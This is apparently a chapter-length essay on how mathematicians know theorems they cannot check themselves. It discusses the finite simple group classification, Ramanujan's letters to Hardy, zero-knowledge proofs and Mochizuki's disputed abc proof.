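John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how long certain short-lived particles last. None of the authors could have done the whole experiment, and many could not have said how others had arrived at some of the numbers. Hardwig argued that if you have good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for a claim, you have good reason to believe it yourself, even though you don't have theirs. On his account, either each physicist knows the result vicariously, without having most of the evidence, or only the group knows it. The second option preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it, but it means that no individual person knows the result.

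Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think both descriptions can be right, because people can know different things about a theorem. They distinguish knowing that it is true from knowing its proof, which means understanding the argument and being able to carry out most of it. They also distinguish knowing a theorem by having carried out the proof, whether by inventing it or working through someone else's.

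Grace can know that the classification is true, just as newspaper readers can know that the Higgs boson exists because physicists at CERN found it. But nobody knows the proof in the demanding sense. Ronald Solomon, one of the three main writers of the rewritten version, has said that nobody has read the whole proof. Gorenstein could not follow a paper by John Walter that the proof relied on, and he told an interviewer in 1981 that the referee could not follow it either.

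Habgood-Coote and Tanswell therefore argue that if anyone has known the proof, it is the community of group theorists. They compare the community with NASA, which knows how to build a space shuttle because one person can design the software, another can make the fuel, and so on. Similarly, each contributor to the classification could explain and teach their own part, and a few people at the centre could say how the parts fitted together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that the community knew the proof in this sense in 2004, when Aschbacher and Smith filled the gap.

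This argument depends heavily on the people who connect what the others know. Suppose three neighbours each know one of the facts that together explain a house fire. If they never speak to one another, it would be odd to say that they collectively understand the fire. Gorenstein supplied much of the connection for the classification with a sixteen-step plan in 1971 that showed which cases still needed work. But he died in 1992, and other contributors had also died by 2004. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell admit that by then there may have been parts of the proof that no living person understood.

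The false assertion from 1986 raises a more serious difficulty. Group theorists have long accepted that the proof contains "local" errors, which a specialist could fix on the spot. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if the experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Axiom's repair included a new proof of the unbalanced group theorem, and Axiom says the work also produced a new result in group theory. If this counts as substantial new mathematics, the error was not local, and in 2004 group theorists knew most of a proof and wrongly believed they had the rest. They could still have known that the theorem was true, but only if they had some other reason to believe it.

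Gorenstein argued that the list of finite simple groups was complete because so many people had studied these groups for so long, from so many directions, that they would have come across any that was missing. In the same way, someone who hasn't heard that their country is at war can conclude that it isn't, provided that the news would have reached them. Gorenstein's argument was weaker in 1980 than it sounds, since the same community had failed to notice that the quasithin proof was missing. A colleague once asked John Thompson, who won a Fields Medal largely for his work on these groups, to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a group that everyone had missed. Thompson thought he would have no chance of finding one.

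Knowledge that a community holds in pieces can also disappear. Smith said of the older generation, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Solomon and his colleagues began the rewritten proof partly to prevent this. They plan twelve volumes and have published at least eight, according to Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023). In his 2017 talk *All About the CFSG*, Solomon quotes a referee who predicted that soon nobody would understand the proof, if anyone still did. Eva could work out Euclid's proof again by herself, but if the specialists forgot this one, rebuilding it would take decades of work or a great deal of help from machines.

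### Reasoning at second hand

People can know a theorem a priori, by reasoning alone. It is less clear whether Grace knows the classification a priori when all she has is other people's word. Tyler Burge, who holds that memory can preserve a belief's original justification, thinks that testimony can do something similar. On his view, we are entitled to accept what someone intelligibly presents as true, without first having evidence about the speaker, unless we have a reason not to. Hearing or reading the words only gives us access to the claim, as seeing chalk marks gives a student access to a proof on a blackboard. If the speaker's justification is a priori, the listener's knowledge can be too.

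Anna-Sara Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues that testimony cannot give a priori knowledge, because the listener must be justified in thinking that someone has made the claim, and that justification comes from perception. A student who has followed a proof on the blackboard can forget who wrote it and what the handwriting looked like, and the steps will still support the theorem. But if Grace found out that nobody had ever asserted the classification, and that she had misread a sentence about something else, she would have no reason left to believe it.

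For a short theorem and a speaker nobody has cause to doubt, the dispute is close. For the classification, Malmgren's conclusion seems right even on Burge's terms. Burge's entitlement lasts only until there is a reason for doubt, and anyone who knows the theorem's history has several. To answer them, Grace has to appeal to facts she can learn only by observation, such as how many specialists have searched for other groups and whether they would have announced one. The same goes for Gorenstein and everyone else who has believed the whole theorem, since each of them had to trust others for most of the proof. It seems to follow that nobody has known the theorem a priori, although its proof consists only of reasoning.

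### A proof that works on strangers

Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, considers why mathematicians care whether a reader has to trust the author. Puzzlingly, they refuse to count certain very reliable arguments as proofs, including those based on a test for prime numbers. If 91 were prime, then raising any whole number from 1 to 90 to the 45th power and dividing by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90. For 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is not prime. However, 18 of the 90 numbers do leave 1 or 90, so someone who picked one of the 90 at random ten times would have a 1 in 5¹⁰ chance, or about one in ten million, of getting a misleading answer every time.

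Now suppose Grace receives a note saying that the writer tried 9, 10 and 12, and that 91 passed each time. She can check all three calculations, and they are correct. But whether they are good evidence depends on how the writer chose the numbers, and she can't tell that from the note. The writer may have picked them at random and been unlucky, or tried twenty others first and left them out.

Easwaran argues that a proof should be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert should become convinced "just by consideration of each of the steps in the proof", without knowing anything about the person who wrote it. Long proofs can easily contain mistakes, so a transferable proof may be less reliable than a run of random tests, but anybody with the right training can look for the mistakes.

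The classification as a whole is not transferable, because no expert could get through all of it. A team could divide the work, but each member would then have to take the others' word, which Easwaran wants a proof to make unnecessary. Perhaps only the separate papers need to be transferable, but some of them did poorly by that standard too. Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper by Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein and readily admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details." The group theorists were also a close circle who shared techniques in person and results before publication, and outsiders found it hard to contribute. An outsider with the right general training might have had the papers and still lacked knowledge the authors assumed everybody had.

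Experts can disagree about whether even a half-page proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument about the integral of 1/x. It took the standard formula for the integral of xᵏ, which fails when k is −1, and let k approach −1. About a quarter judged the proof valid and the rest invalid. The argument gives the right answer, but it swaps the order of two limiting processes without showing that this is allowed, and readers differed over whether a proof may leave that out.

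### Reading for ideas

Mathematicians do not check every published proof they read. Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading departments in the United States. The respondents said that they usually read published proofs for ideas and methods rather than to check their correctness, and that they commonly relied on the reputation of the author and the journal. They described refereeing as a very different activity. But Habgood-Coote and Tanswell mention research suggesting that referees quite often accept papers without going through every detail, so a reader who relies on the referee's check may also be relying on the author for the details the referee skipped.

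A survey records what people say they do, and mathematicians might underestimate how much a name affects them. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) tested this in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. One argument they used was for the claim that a million sevens in a row appear somewhere in the decimal digits of π. The digits look random, and every finite pattern turns up in an endless random sequence. This is a good reason to expect the sevens but not a proof, because nobody has shown that the digits behave randomly. Some participants were told that the argument came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and others saw it without a name. Both undergraduates and research mathematicians found it more persuasive when it was attributed to Gowers.

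Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that an author's name affects readers' judgement of an argument only when they are already unsure about it. Relying on the name in that situation is fairly sensible. If Gowers thinks an argument is worth making, he has probably considered the obvious objections, and a reader who can't fully judge the argument learns something from that. But it also means that reputation has the most influence where readers are least able to notice a mistake.

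### Twenty-two years in print

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described what can go wrong. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem claiming that a kind of algebra whose rules hold exactly could describe every shape, if two shapes count as the same when one can be stretched and bent into the other. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that this algebra could not even describe the surface of a ball. Sliding two wrappings of that surface around each other can leave a twist that cannot be undone, and an algebra with exact rules cannot record it.

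Simpson was right, but he could not say which step of the published proof was wrong, so other people could not tell whether the theorem or the counterexample was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar criticism and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper and twenty-two after his own. By his account, his and Kapranov's strong reputations helped to keep the matter unsettled, because nobody challenged them.

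The proof lacked what Easwaran calls convertibility, which means that someone who finds a counterexample to the theorem can trace it to the step that fails. If anyone had done that in 1998, the fame of Kapranov and Voevodsky would hardly have mattered. Both were honest and highly competent, as Hardwig's account of when to trust experts requires. In a later paper Hardwig adds that experts must also judge the limits of their own knowledge well, which Kapranov and Voevodsky failed to do.

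The case counts against the idea that publication and a distinguished author are enough to justify relying on a theorem. It counts less against relying on other mathematicians in general, since Voevodsky also reports that Simpson's paper raised enough doubt to stop people from using the theorem. Even readers who could not tell who was right learned not to rely on it.

The classification differs mainly in how much people stood to gain by finding a mistake. A new sporadic group would have made its discoverer famous, and specialists searched hard for one. Finding an error in a proof is less rewarding. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell note that journals do not publish such errors systematically, and that someone who finds one normally just writes to the author. So the long absence of reported mistakes was good evidence for the list but much weaker evidence for the proof. The list has not changed since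 the last sporadic group appeared in 1975, while people were still repairing the proof in 2026.

Grace can therefore rely on the list with confidence, and she could have done so before the latest repair. The number of papers that cite the list should not impress her, however, because using it to prove things does not usually reveal what is missing from it. Her confidence should rest instead on how many people have tried to prove the theorem again or to find another group. Axiom's check adds a great deal, but she still has to trust its definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, its writer had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

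She can also say in one sentence of her paper exactly where she uses the classification. If someone found a twenty-seventh sporadic group, her readers would then know which of her theorems to doubt and which step to check first.

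## Ramanujan's letters to Hardy: results sent without proofs

Grace can rely on the classification because specialists have spent decades looking for a group missing from the list. In early 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had to decide how far to trust a stranger's theorems, which no specialist had looked at.

### A clerk in Madras

In a letter dated 16 January, Srinivasa Ramanujan introduced himself to Hardy as a clerk in the accounts department of the Madras Port Trust on £20 a year. He had no university education, and he wrote that local mathematicians called his results "startling". Because he was poor, he hoped Hardy would help him publish anything of value. According to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, he enclosed at least eleven pages containing more than 120 results.

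Ramanujan admitted that he had left out "the actual investigations". The book that had taught him most, G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, lists 6,165 theorems, often with little more than a cross-reference for a proof. In *Ramanujan*, Hardy (1940) thought that Ramanujan had copied this style of presentation. Daily Quiddity (2015) suggests the more practical reason that paper was expensive. Ramanujan worked on a slate and copied only the results.

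Ramanujan had written to other mathematicians before Hardy. Hardy's collaborator J. E. Littlewood recalled many years later that H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson had also received letters, and neither had replied. Hardy nearly ignored his too. In an account that the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai reproduces, he glanced at the pages, went back to his newspaper and decided that Ramanujan was a fraud. But the theorems bothered him all day, and in the evening he went through them with Littlewood.

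Hardy answered on 8 February. MacTutor's *8th February* quotes the opening, where he says he must see proofs of some of the assertions before he can judge them properly. He sorts the results into three classes: those already known or easily derived from known theorems, those that are new but more curious than important, and those that seem new and important. Wolfram reports that, at that stage, Hardy put only the results about counting prime numbers in the third class.

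Five days earlier, without waiting for the proofs, Hardy had written to the India Office in London to ask how he could bring Ramanujan to Cambridge, according to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences' *Hardy to Ramanujan*.

### Three formulas

One of the formulas in the letter was

coth π/1⁷ + coth 2π/2⁷ + coth 3π/3⁷ + … = 19π⁷/56700

The function coth x is (e²ˣ + 1)/(e²ˣ − 1), which is slightly above 1 for the values of x in this sum. Anyone with a table of logarithms can test the formula. The first ten terms add up to 1.0120911, and the right-hand side is 1.0120912. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a patient fraud could have chosen the numbers 19 and 56,700 to produce such close agreement. To rule this out, a sceptic would need to calculate more decimal places than a choice of two such numbers could match.

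Hardy's lectures describe other ways of testing. Some results he recognised, including a formula of Laplace's and one that L. J. Rogers had published in 1907. He was an expert on integrals, so he tried to prove two of Ramanujan's himself, and succeeded with more trouble than he had expected. Then there were formulas that he could neither recognise nor prove, such as this one, in which a stands for e^(−2π), or about 0.00187:

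1/(1 + a/(1 + a²/(1 + a³/(1 + …)))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5)

The powers of *a* shrink so fast that the left-hand side is easy to calculate, and both sides come to 0.99813604. But this agreement doesn't explain why an infinite continued fraction should be connected to the square root of 5. Hardy wrote that this formula and two like it "defeated me completely". Rogers and G. N. Watson later found proofs.

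Numerical tests can also mislead. Dividing 1 by the series 1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + … gives another series, 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …. Ramanujan claimed that the number in front of xⁿ is always the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh π√n − sinh π√n/(π√n))

where cosh x and sinh x are half the sum and half the difference of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. For n = 4 the expression is 14.07, and the rule gives the right answer for every n from 1 to 19. For n = 20 it gives 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true number is 7,336. The expression is still a very good approximation, and Hardy considered the false claim one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

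### "The lunatic asylum"

Ramanujan replied on 27 February without the proofs. He explained that he had already tried his methods on a professor in London, M. J. M. Hill, telling him that under his theory

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12

If he told Hardy this, he wrote, Hardy would "at once point out to me the lunatic asylum as my goal".

Someone might arrive at this sum by writing S = 1 + 2 + 3 + …, so that 4S = 4 + 8 + 12 + …. Subtracting 4 from the 2 in S, 8 from the 4, and so on, leaves 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. For x between 0 and 1, the series 1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + … equals 1/(1 + x)², which approaches 1/4 as x approaches 1. If we allow 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … to have the value 1/4, then S − 4S = 1/4, and S = −1/12.

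Hill (1912) objected that the sum is infinite and that Ramanujan had fallen into the pitfalls of divergent series, which have no finite total. He recommended a textbook. In a second letter, quoted in Rao's *Life and work of the Mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan*, he called Ramanujan a man of some ability who had "got on the wrong lines". Hill was right that the sum is infinite in the ordinary sense, but a standard method using the zeta function assigns values to some divergent series, and it gives −1/12 for this one. Physicists use this value in certain calculations.

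Ramanujan knew that a reader who saw his premises would probably stop reading, so he asked Hardy to start with the conclusions: "Verify the results I give". If they agreed with what Hardy could prove by accepted methods, Hardy should grant that there might be some truth in the foundations. The results were meant to support the method, rather than the other way around. The request was reasonable, since a method that keeps producing correct results, including surprising ones, probably has something right about it. But correct results do not show where the method stops working.

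Ramanujan gave other reasons for not sending proofs. He feared that he could not explain everything in a letter, and he said that he was half starving and needed an eminent person's good opinion to get a scholarship. Littlewood suspected that he was afraid of theft. Ramanujan wrote in a letter of 17 April (*S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*, 1913) that the suspicion had pained him, and that he had had the method for eight years and had found nobody to appreciate it.

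### A fraud of genius

According to the account of Hardy's day, he asked himself whether a fraud of genius was more or less likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. He made a similar argument in his lectures. Science Musings (1987) quotes his remark that the strangest formulas must be true because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them." He added that the writer of the letters must be honest, since great mathematicians are more common than "thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill".

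Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this reasoning explicit:

odds after the letter = odds before the letter × (chance that a genius would send such a letter ÷ chance that a fraud would)

Hardy gave no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose that for every unknown genius who writes to a Cambridge mathematician, a million frauds and cranks do, so the odds that a given letter comes from a genius are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that one genius in ten would send pages like Ramanujan's, but only one fraud or crank in a hundred million could. A genius is then 10,000,000 times as likely as a fraud or crank to send such pages, so the odds after reading them are 10 to 1 in favour of genius, a probability of about 91 per cent.

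The conclusion depends almost entirely on the last estimate. If one fraud in a million could have produced those pages, the odds would be 10 to 1 against genius. Making that estimate requires knowing how hard it is to invent such formulas, and Hardy was unusually well placed to judge this after years of work on integrals and series. Baker and Hobson worked in fields further from Ramanujan's. They may have seen a strange letter much like all the others, in which case ignoring it was not unreasonable.

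The same rule shows how confirmed results support unconfirmed ones. Suppose Hardy thinks Ramanujan's way of handling series is equally likely to be sound or unreliable. If it is sound, 99 in 100 of the results are right, and if it is unreliable, only half are. Each result Hardy confirms multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.99/0.5, or almost 2. After five, the odds are about 30 to 1, and the chance that the next result is right has risen from about 75 per cent to 97 per cent. A single wrong result would divide the odds by 50.

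Some of the confirmed results are better evidence of Ramanujan's ability than others. The formula that Rogers had already published was certainly true, but a fraud could have copied it. The integrals that Hardy had to prove for himself were better evidence that Ramanujan had made his own discoveries. Harder results are also stronger evidence that his method was reliable, since a hit-and-miss method would seldom get them right.

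### The primes

Ramanujan was proudest of his claims about prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and no simple formula gives the exact number up to a given point. Ramanujan said that his formula would give the number for any point up to 100 million, generally with no error and sometimes with an error of 1 or 2. Hardy compared the formula with the actual counts in his lectures.

| Up to | Number of primes | Error in the formula |
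|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 216,816 | 0 |
| 5,000,000 | 348,513 | −64 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | +88 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | +97 |

When Hardy told Ramanujan that the formula was wrong, Ramanujan answered that it would be good enough for practical purposes. It would, since an error of 97 in nearly six million is tiny, but he had claimed far more. The only checks Hardy found in Ramanujan's letters were for numbers up to 50, 300 and 1,000, where the error is at most 0.2.

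Ramanujan sent a proof with his April letter. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, Hardy goes through the argument step by step. He accepts the opening steps, then finds a true step that Ramanujan had not justified and one that he does not believe, though he cannot think of a counterexample on the spot. He and Littlewood had proved another step themselves, with great difficulty. He concludes that with so many gaps, "it is no wonder that the result is wrong."

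The lectures contain a counterexample to what seems to be the step he did not believe. Ramanujan had shown that for a certain function f, the alternating sum f(y) − f(2y) + f(3y) − … approaches a fixed value as y shrinks towards zero. He inferred that f(y) also approaches a fixed value. The counterexample is f(y) = cos(2π log₂ y)/y. Doubling y adds 1 to log₂ y, which leaves the cosine unchanged, so f(2y) is always half of f(y). The even-numbered terms therefore make up half of the whole series, and changing their signs makes the sum 0 for every y. But f(y) swings between larger and larger positive and negative values as y shrinks.

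Ramanujan's argument used a different function, but he needed a reason why it could not fluctuate in the same way, and he had none. The primes do fluctuate this way because of the complex zeros of the zeta function, which are the values involving the square root of −1 at which it equals 0. There are infinitely many of these zeros, but Ramanujan assumed there were none. The 1994 study *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* calls his argument fascinating but unsound.

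So the results that Hardy had first singled out as new and important were the ones that failed. Yet in the letter criticising them he said he had no reason to doubt the results on continued fractions (fractions within fractions, like the second formula above) or elliptic functions, because the difficulties there were of an entirely different kind. Calculating a few more decimal places will normally expose a false identity between two numbers, but a false claim about how the primes behave for ever can agree with every calculation anyone makes. Gauss and others believed that another formula, the logarithmic integral, always overestimates the number of primes once the numbers are large. Every count known to Hardy, up to a thousand million, supported this, but Littlewood proved that it fails infinitely often.

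In Bayesian terms, Hardy needed to set separate odds for each subject that Ramanujan was right. Confirming a result about series was evidence that Ramanujan's methods worked on series. It was only weak evidence for his claims about primes unless the same methods were reliable there, and Hardy knew from his own work that they were not. Someone who knew only that Ramanujan had repeatedly been right would have believed the prime formula too.

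### What Ramanujan understood

Unlike Anna, Ramanujan found his formulas himself, but he could not always say why they were true. In the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (Hardy, 1921), Hardy says that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction from examples, and was "entirely unable to give any coherent account" of it. Littlewood doubted that Ramanujan had a clear idea of what a proof was. If some reasoning and numerical evidence together made him certain, he looked no further.

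However, Bruce Berndt, who studied the notebooks, thinks that Ramanujan could have proved most of his results and chose not to. Rao reports that S. Narayana Iyer, a manager at the Port Trust who worked on mathematics with Ramanujan in the evenings, begged him to add ten steps between every two he wrote. Ramanujan asked why he should, when it was so simple and clear to him. This suggests that he often had an argument and left most of it out. Hardy admits that he hardly ever asked Ramanujan how he had found a result, although Ramanujan would have given a straight answer. It seemed ridiculous to Hardy to worry him about old theorems when he was producing half a dozen new ones almost every day.

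Ramanujan's second letter to Hardy contains perhaps the best evidence that he understood his results. He remarks that one of his theorems on continued fractions is a special case of another, which is a special case of a third, which is a special case of a general theorem. Someone who had stumbled on the formula with the square root of 5 could not have known that. Like David, who adapted the dots to the even numbers, Ramanujan could change the problem and still solve it. If understanding is judged by abilities, he understood continued fractions better than anyone in Cambridge, even though he lacked rigorous proofs of many of his theorems.

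On primes, by contrast, Ramanujan had a chain of reasoning, some of it excellent, but it would have misled him whenever he relied on it. Hardy thought that nobody could really understand the theory of primes, or have sound instincts about it, without mastering the proofs. That may be true of primes, but Ramanujan's work on series and continued fractions is a strong counterexample to the same claim about mathematics in general.

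### A traveller who forgot the proofs

Suppose Hugo, a man from a later century, arrives in Cambridge in 1913. He has read a good deal about mathematics but has never been able to prove much. He remembers that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power the sum of two fourth powers, and so on. He is right about everything he tells Hardy.

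Hardy would have no reason to believe Hugo. Plenty of cranks in 1913 could have written the same sentences, so the letter would be almost no evidence that Hugo was a traveller. Every true claim also has false alternatives that Hardy couldn't rule out. In 1913 mathematicians knew that five colours were enough for any map but not whether four were, so "some maps need five" would have seemed as plausible as the truth. Hugo might also misremember a detail, as Anna did when she wrote 2ac for 4ac, and neither he nor Hardy could tell.

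Questions would only make matters worse for Hugo. If Hardy asked which maps are the hardest to colour, or whether the result still holds on the surface of a ring, Hugo could answer only if he happened to have read about it, because he could not work anything out. Ramanujan, however, gained by being questioned. Hardy's colleague E. H. Neville met him in Madras and talked to him about his methods. In a letter that the Institute of Mathematical Sciences reproduces, Neville then told the authorities there that conversation had replaced his belief in Ramanujan's ability "by certainty".

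Hugo needs claims that would be very hard to find in 1913 but that Hardy could check without trusting him. Euler had conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. If Hugo can remember five numbers, he can show Hardy that this is false:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found this example with a computer in 1966. In 1913 a crank would have had almost no chance of finding it, and Hardy could have checked it in a few minutes. The example would give him a reason to take Hugo's other memories seriously, though it would not prove that four colours are enough.

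### Hard to find, easy to check

Ten years before Ramanujan's letter, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole had given a celebrated demonstration of this kind. In the seventeenth century Marin Mersenne had listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, but his method did not reveal any factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, as Eric Temple Bell later told the story, Cole walked to the blackboard without a word and worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1. He then multiplied

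193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

by hand. The answers were the same, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and he sat down to applause. Bell says that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

A known theorem narrows the search, because any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 134. But 193,707,721 is the 1,445,580th number of that form, so finding it by trying them in order would take an enormous amount of division. Checking Cole's answer takes a single long multiplication, which his audience could do without trusting him or knowing how he had found the factors.

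Sometimes a person wants to show that they have a method without giving it away. In the early sixteenth century Scipione del Ferro worked out how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, and passed the secret to his student Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in which each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's problems depended on this type of equation. One was to find a number that makes 6 when added to its own cube root. The answer is about 4.366, whose cube root is about 1.634. Checking this takes one cube root and one addition, though finding the answer without a method is hard.

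Shortly before the deadline Tartaglia discovered the method himself, and he solved all thirty problems within a few hours. Fior, who had del Ferro's formula much as Anna has hers, got almost nowhere with Tartaglia's more varied problems. Tartaglia's answers convinced everyone that he had a general method, because nobody could have guessed thirty of them. He kept the method secret until 1539, when he told Girolamo Cardano, who promised not to publish it. Cardano published it in 1545, after learning that del Ferro had found it first.

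### Proving that one knows a secret

Tartaglia revealed thirty answers to prove that he had a method, and Cole revealed the factors themselves. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir based a system for proving one's identity on a simple example that uses remainders.

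Suppose everyone knows the numbers 77 and 23, and Hugo says he knows a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. His secret is 10, since 100 is 77 + 23. He can prove to Hardy that he knows such a number.

1. Hugo picks a random number, say 6, and keeps it to himself. He squares it and sends Hardy the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 36.
2. Hardy tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number. If it lands tails, he asks for the random number times the secret.
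3. Hugo sends 6 or 60. (If the product were 77 or more, he would send its remainder.)
4. Hardy squares the reply. For heads, he checks that he gets 36. For tails, he checks that 60² leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23, and both leave 58.

They repeat this many times, with a new random number each time.

With numbers this small, Hardy could find the secret by trying every possibility. Real systems replace 77 with the product of two secret primes, hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the square root without those primes.

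A cheat who does not know the secret can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. If he expects tails, he can send 58 in the first step and 5 in the third, because 5² is 25, and 58 × 23 also leaves a remainder of 25. If the coin then lands heads, he needs a number whose square leaves a remainder of 58, which he doesn't have. His chance of passing twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

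Hardy learns nothing about the secret, because he could have produced the cheat's record of 58, tails and 5 by himself. For the same reason, a transcript of the exchange would convince nobody else. The exchange persuades Hardy only because he tossed the coins. An ordinary proof in a journal can convince any competent reader, but it reveals everything.

Cryptographers also had to define what it means for Hugo, or for a computer program, to know the secret, without relying on what he says or believes about himself. Their definition uses an extractor, a procedure that can run the prover, return it to an earlier moment and run it again. An extractor could let Hugo send 36, ask for heads, return him to the moment just after he sent 36 and ask for tails. It would then have 6 and 60, and dividing 60 by 6 gives the secret, 10. Hardy never gets both answers because he cannot return Hugo to an earlier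 moment. A prover counts as knowing the secret if an extractor could efficiently recover it from any prover that convinces the verifier more often than luck would allow.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that such methods work for any claim with a short proof that a computer can check. In principle, someone with a complete formal proof of a theorem could convince a sceptic that they have it without showing any of it, so Littlewood's worry about theft would not arise. The traveller could not do this for the four-colour theorem, because he has no proof for an extractor to recover.

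The definition requires a person to have a proof, but not to understand it. Eva, who understood Euclid's proof as a student and has since forgotten it, would not meet the definition, while someone who had memorised every symbol of a formal proof without understanding any of it would.

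## Mochizuki and the abc conjecture: an argument most experts could not follow

On 30 August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University and already a distinguished mathematician, posted on his website what he claimed was a proof of the abc conjecture. Scientific American's *Math Mystery* describes four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that came out of over a decade of solitary work. Fourteen years later most specialists still cannot reconstruct his argument, and many of them think it has a gap.

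### Sums with few primes

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such a sum is the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. The radical is usually much larger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, for example, it is 2 × 3 × 13 = 78. But 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so for 3 + 125 = 128 the radical is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and c is more than four times as large.

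There are infinitely many exceptions of this kind, including 1 + 8 = 9, 1 + 80 = 81 and 1 + 728 = 729. A power of 9 minus 1 is always divisible by 8, which adds only a single 2 to the radical, so the radical is always less than c. The conjecture is that for any fixed power above 1, even 1.01, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the radical raised to that power. The most extreme sum anyone has found is Eric Reyssat's 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where c is about the radical to the power 1.63.

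A few lines of algebra show why number theorists wanted a proof of the abc conjecture. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 6 and x, y and z have no common factor. The radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so its square is less than z⁶, which is at most zⁿ. The abc conjecture, with the power 2, allows only finitely many such sums, so Fermat's Last Theorem could have only finitely many exceptions from n = 6 onwards. Andrew Wiles proved the whole theorem in the 1990s, but his proof was far longer.

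### Five hundred hours

Mochizuki called his framework inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. It had so much new vocabulary that number theorists could not skim it to see whether the idea was promising. *The biggest mystery in mathematics* (Castelvecchi, 2015) reported that Ivan Fesenko, an early supporter, estimated that an expert would need 500 hours to understand the proof. That is about three months of full-time work on a proof that might turn out to be wrong.

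Supporters organised workshops in Oxford in 2015 and in Kyoto the following year. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in IUT theory* describes the mood at one conference as optimism "mixed with bafflement". An essay in *Inference* (2019) points out that this was unusual. Number theorists could see at once that Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was groundbreaking, even though it contained a mistake, but leading number theorists could not agree on whether Mochizuki's papers were.

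### The step to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that summer, and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof. They located the problem in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper.

Mochizuki first turns the sum a + b = c into an elliptic curve, a curve with an equation such as y² = x(x − a)(x + b). Roughly, one number attached to the curve, Q, reflects how large a, b and c are, and another, D, reflects which primes divide them. Proving abc means showing that Q can be large only if D is also large.

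To do this he takes two copies of the mathematics surrounding the curve and links them. The link matches an object of size Q in one copy with a row of objects in the other, whose sizes are Q, 4Q, 9Q and so on. The length of the row depends on a prime number chosen to suit the curve. That prime is normally large, but if it were 7, the row would stop at 9Q and the average size would be 14Q/3. Leaving out some corrections, Corollary 3.12 would then lead to

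−Q ≤ 2D − (14/3)Q

which rearranges to Q ≤ (6/11)D. This is the kind of limit the conjecture needs.

Scholze and Stix object that nobody can compare sizes in two copies without a fixed way of converting one copy's numbers into the other's, much as comparing prices in two countries requires an exchange rate. They drew a diagram of all the conversions in the argument. If the conversions are consistent, the factors of 4 and 9 disappear and every object in the row counts as Q. The inequality becomes

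−Q ≤ 2D − Q

or 0 ≤ 2D, which is true and gives no information about Q. Changing one of the rates would bring back the 4 and the 9, but then someone who converted an amount all the way round the diagram would return with four or nine times what they started with.

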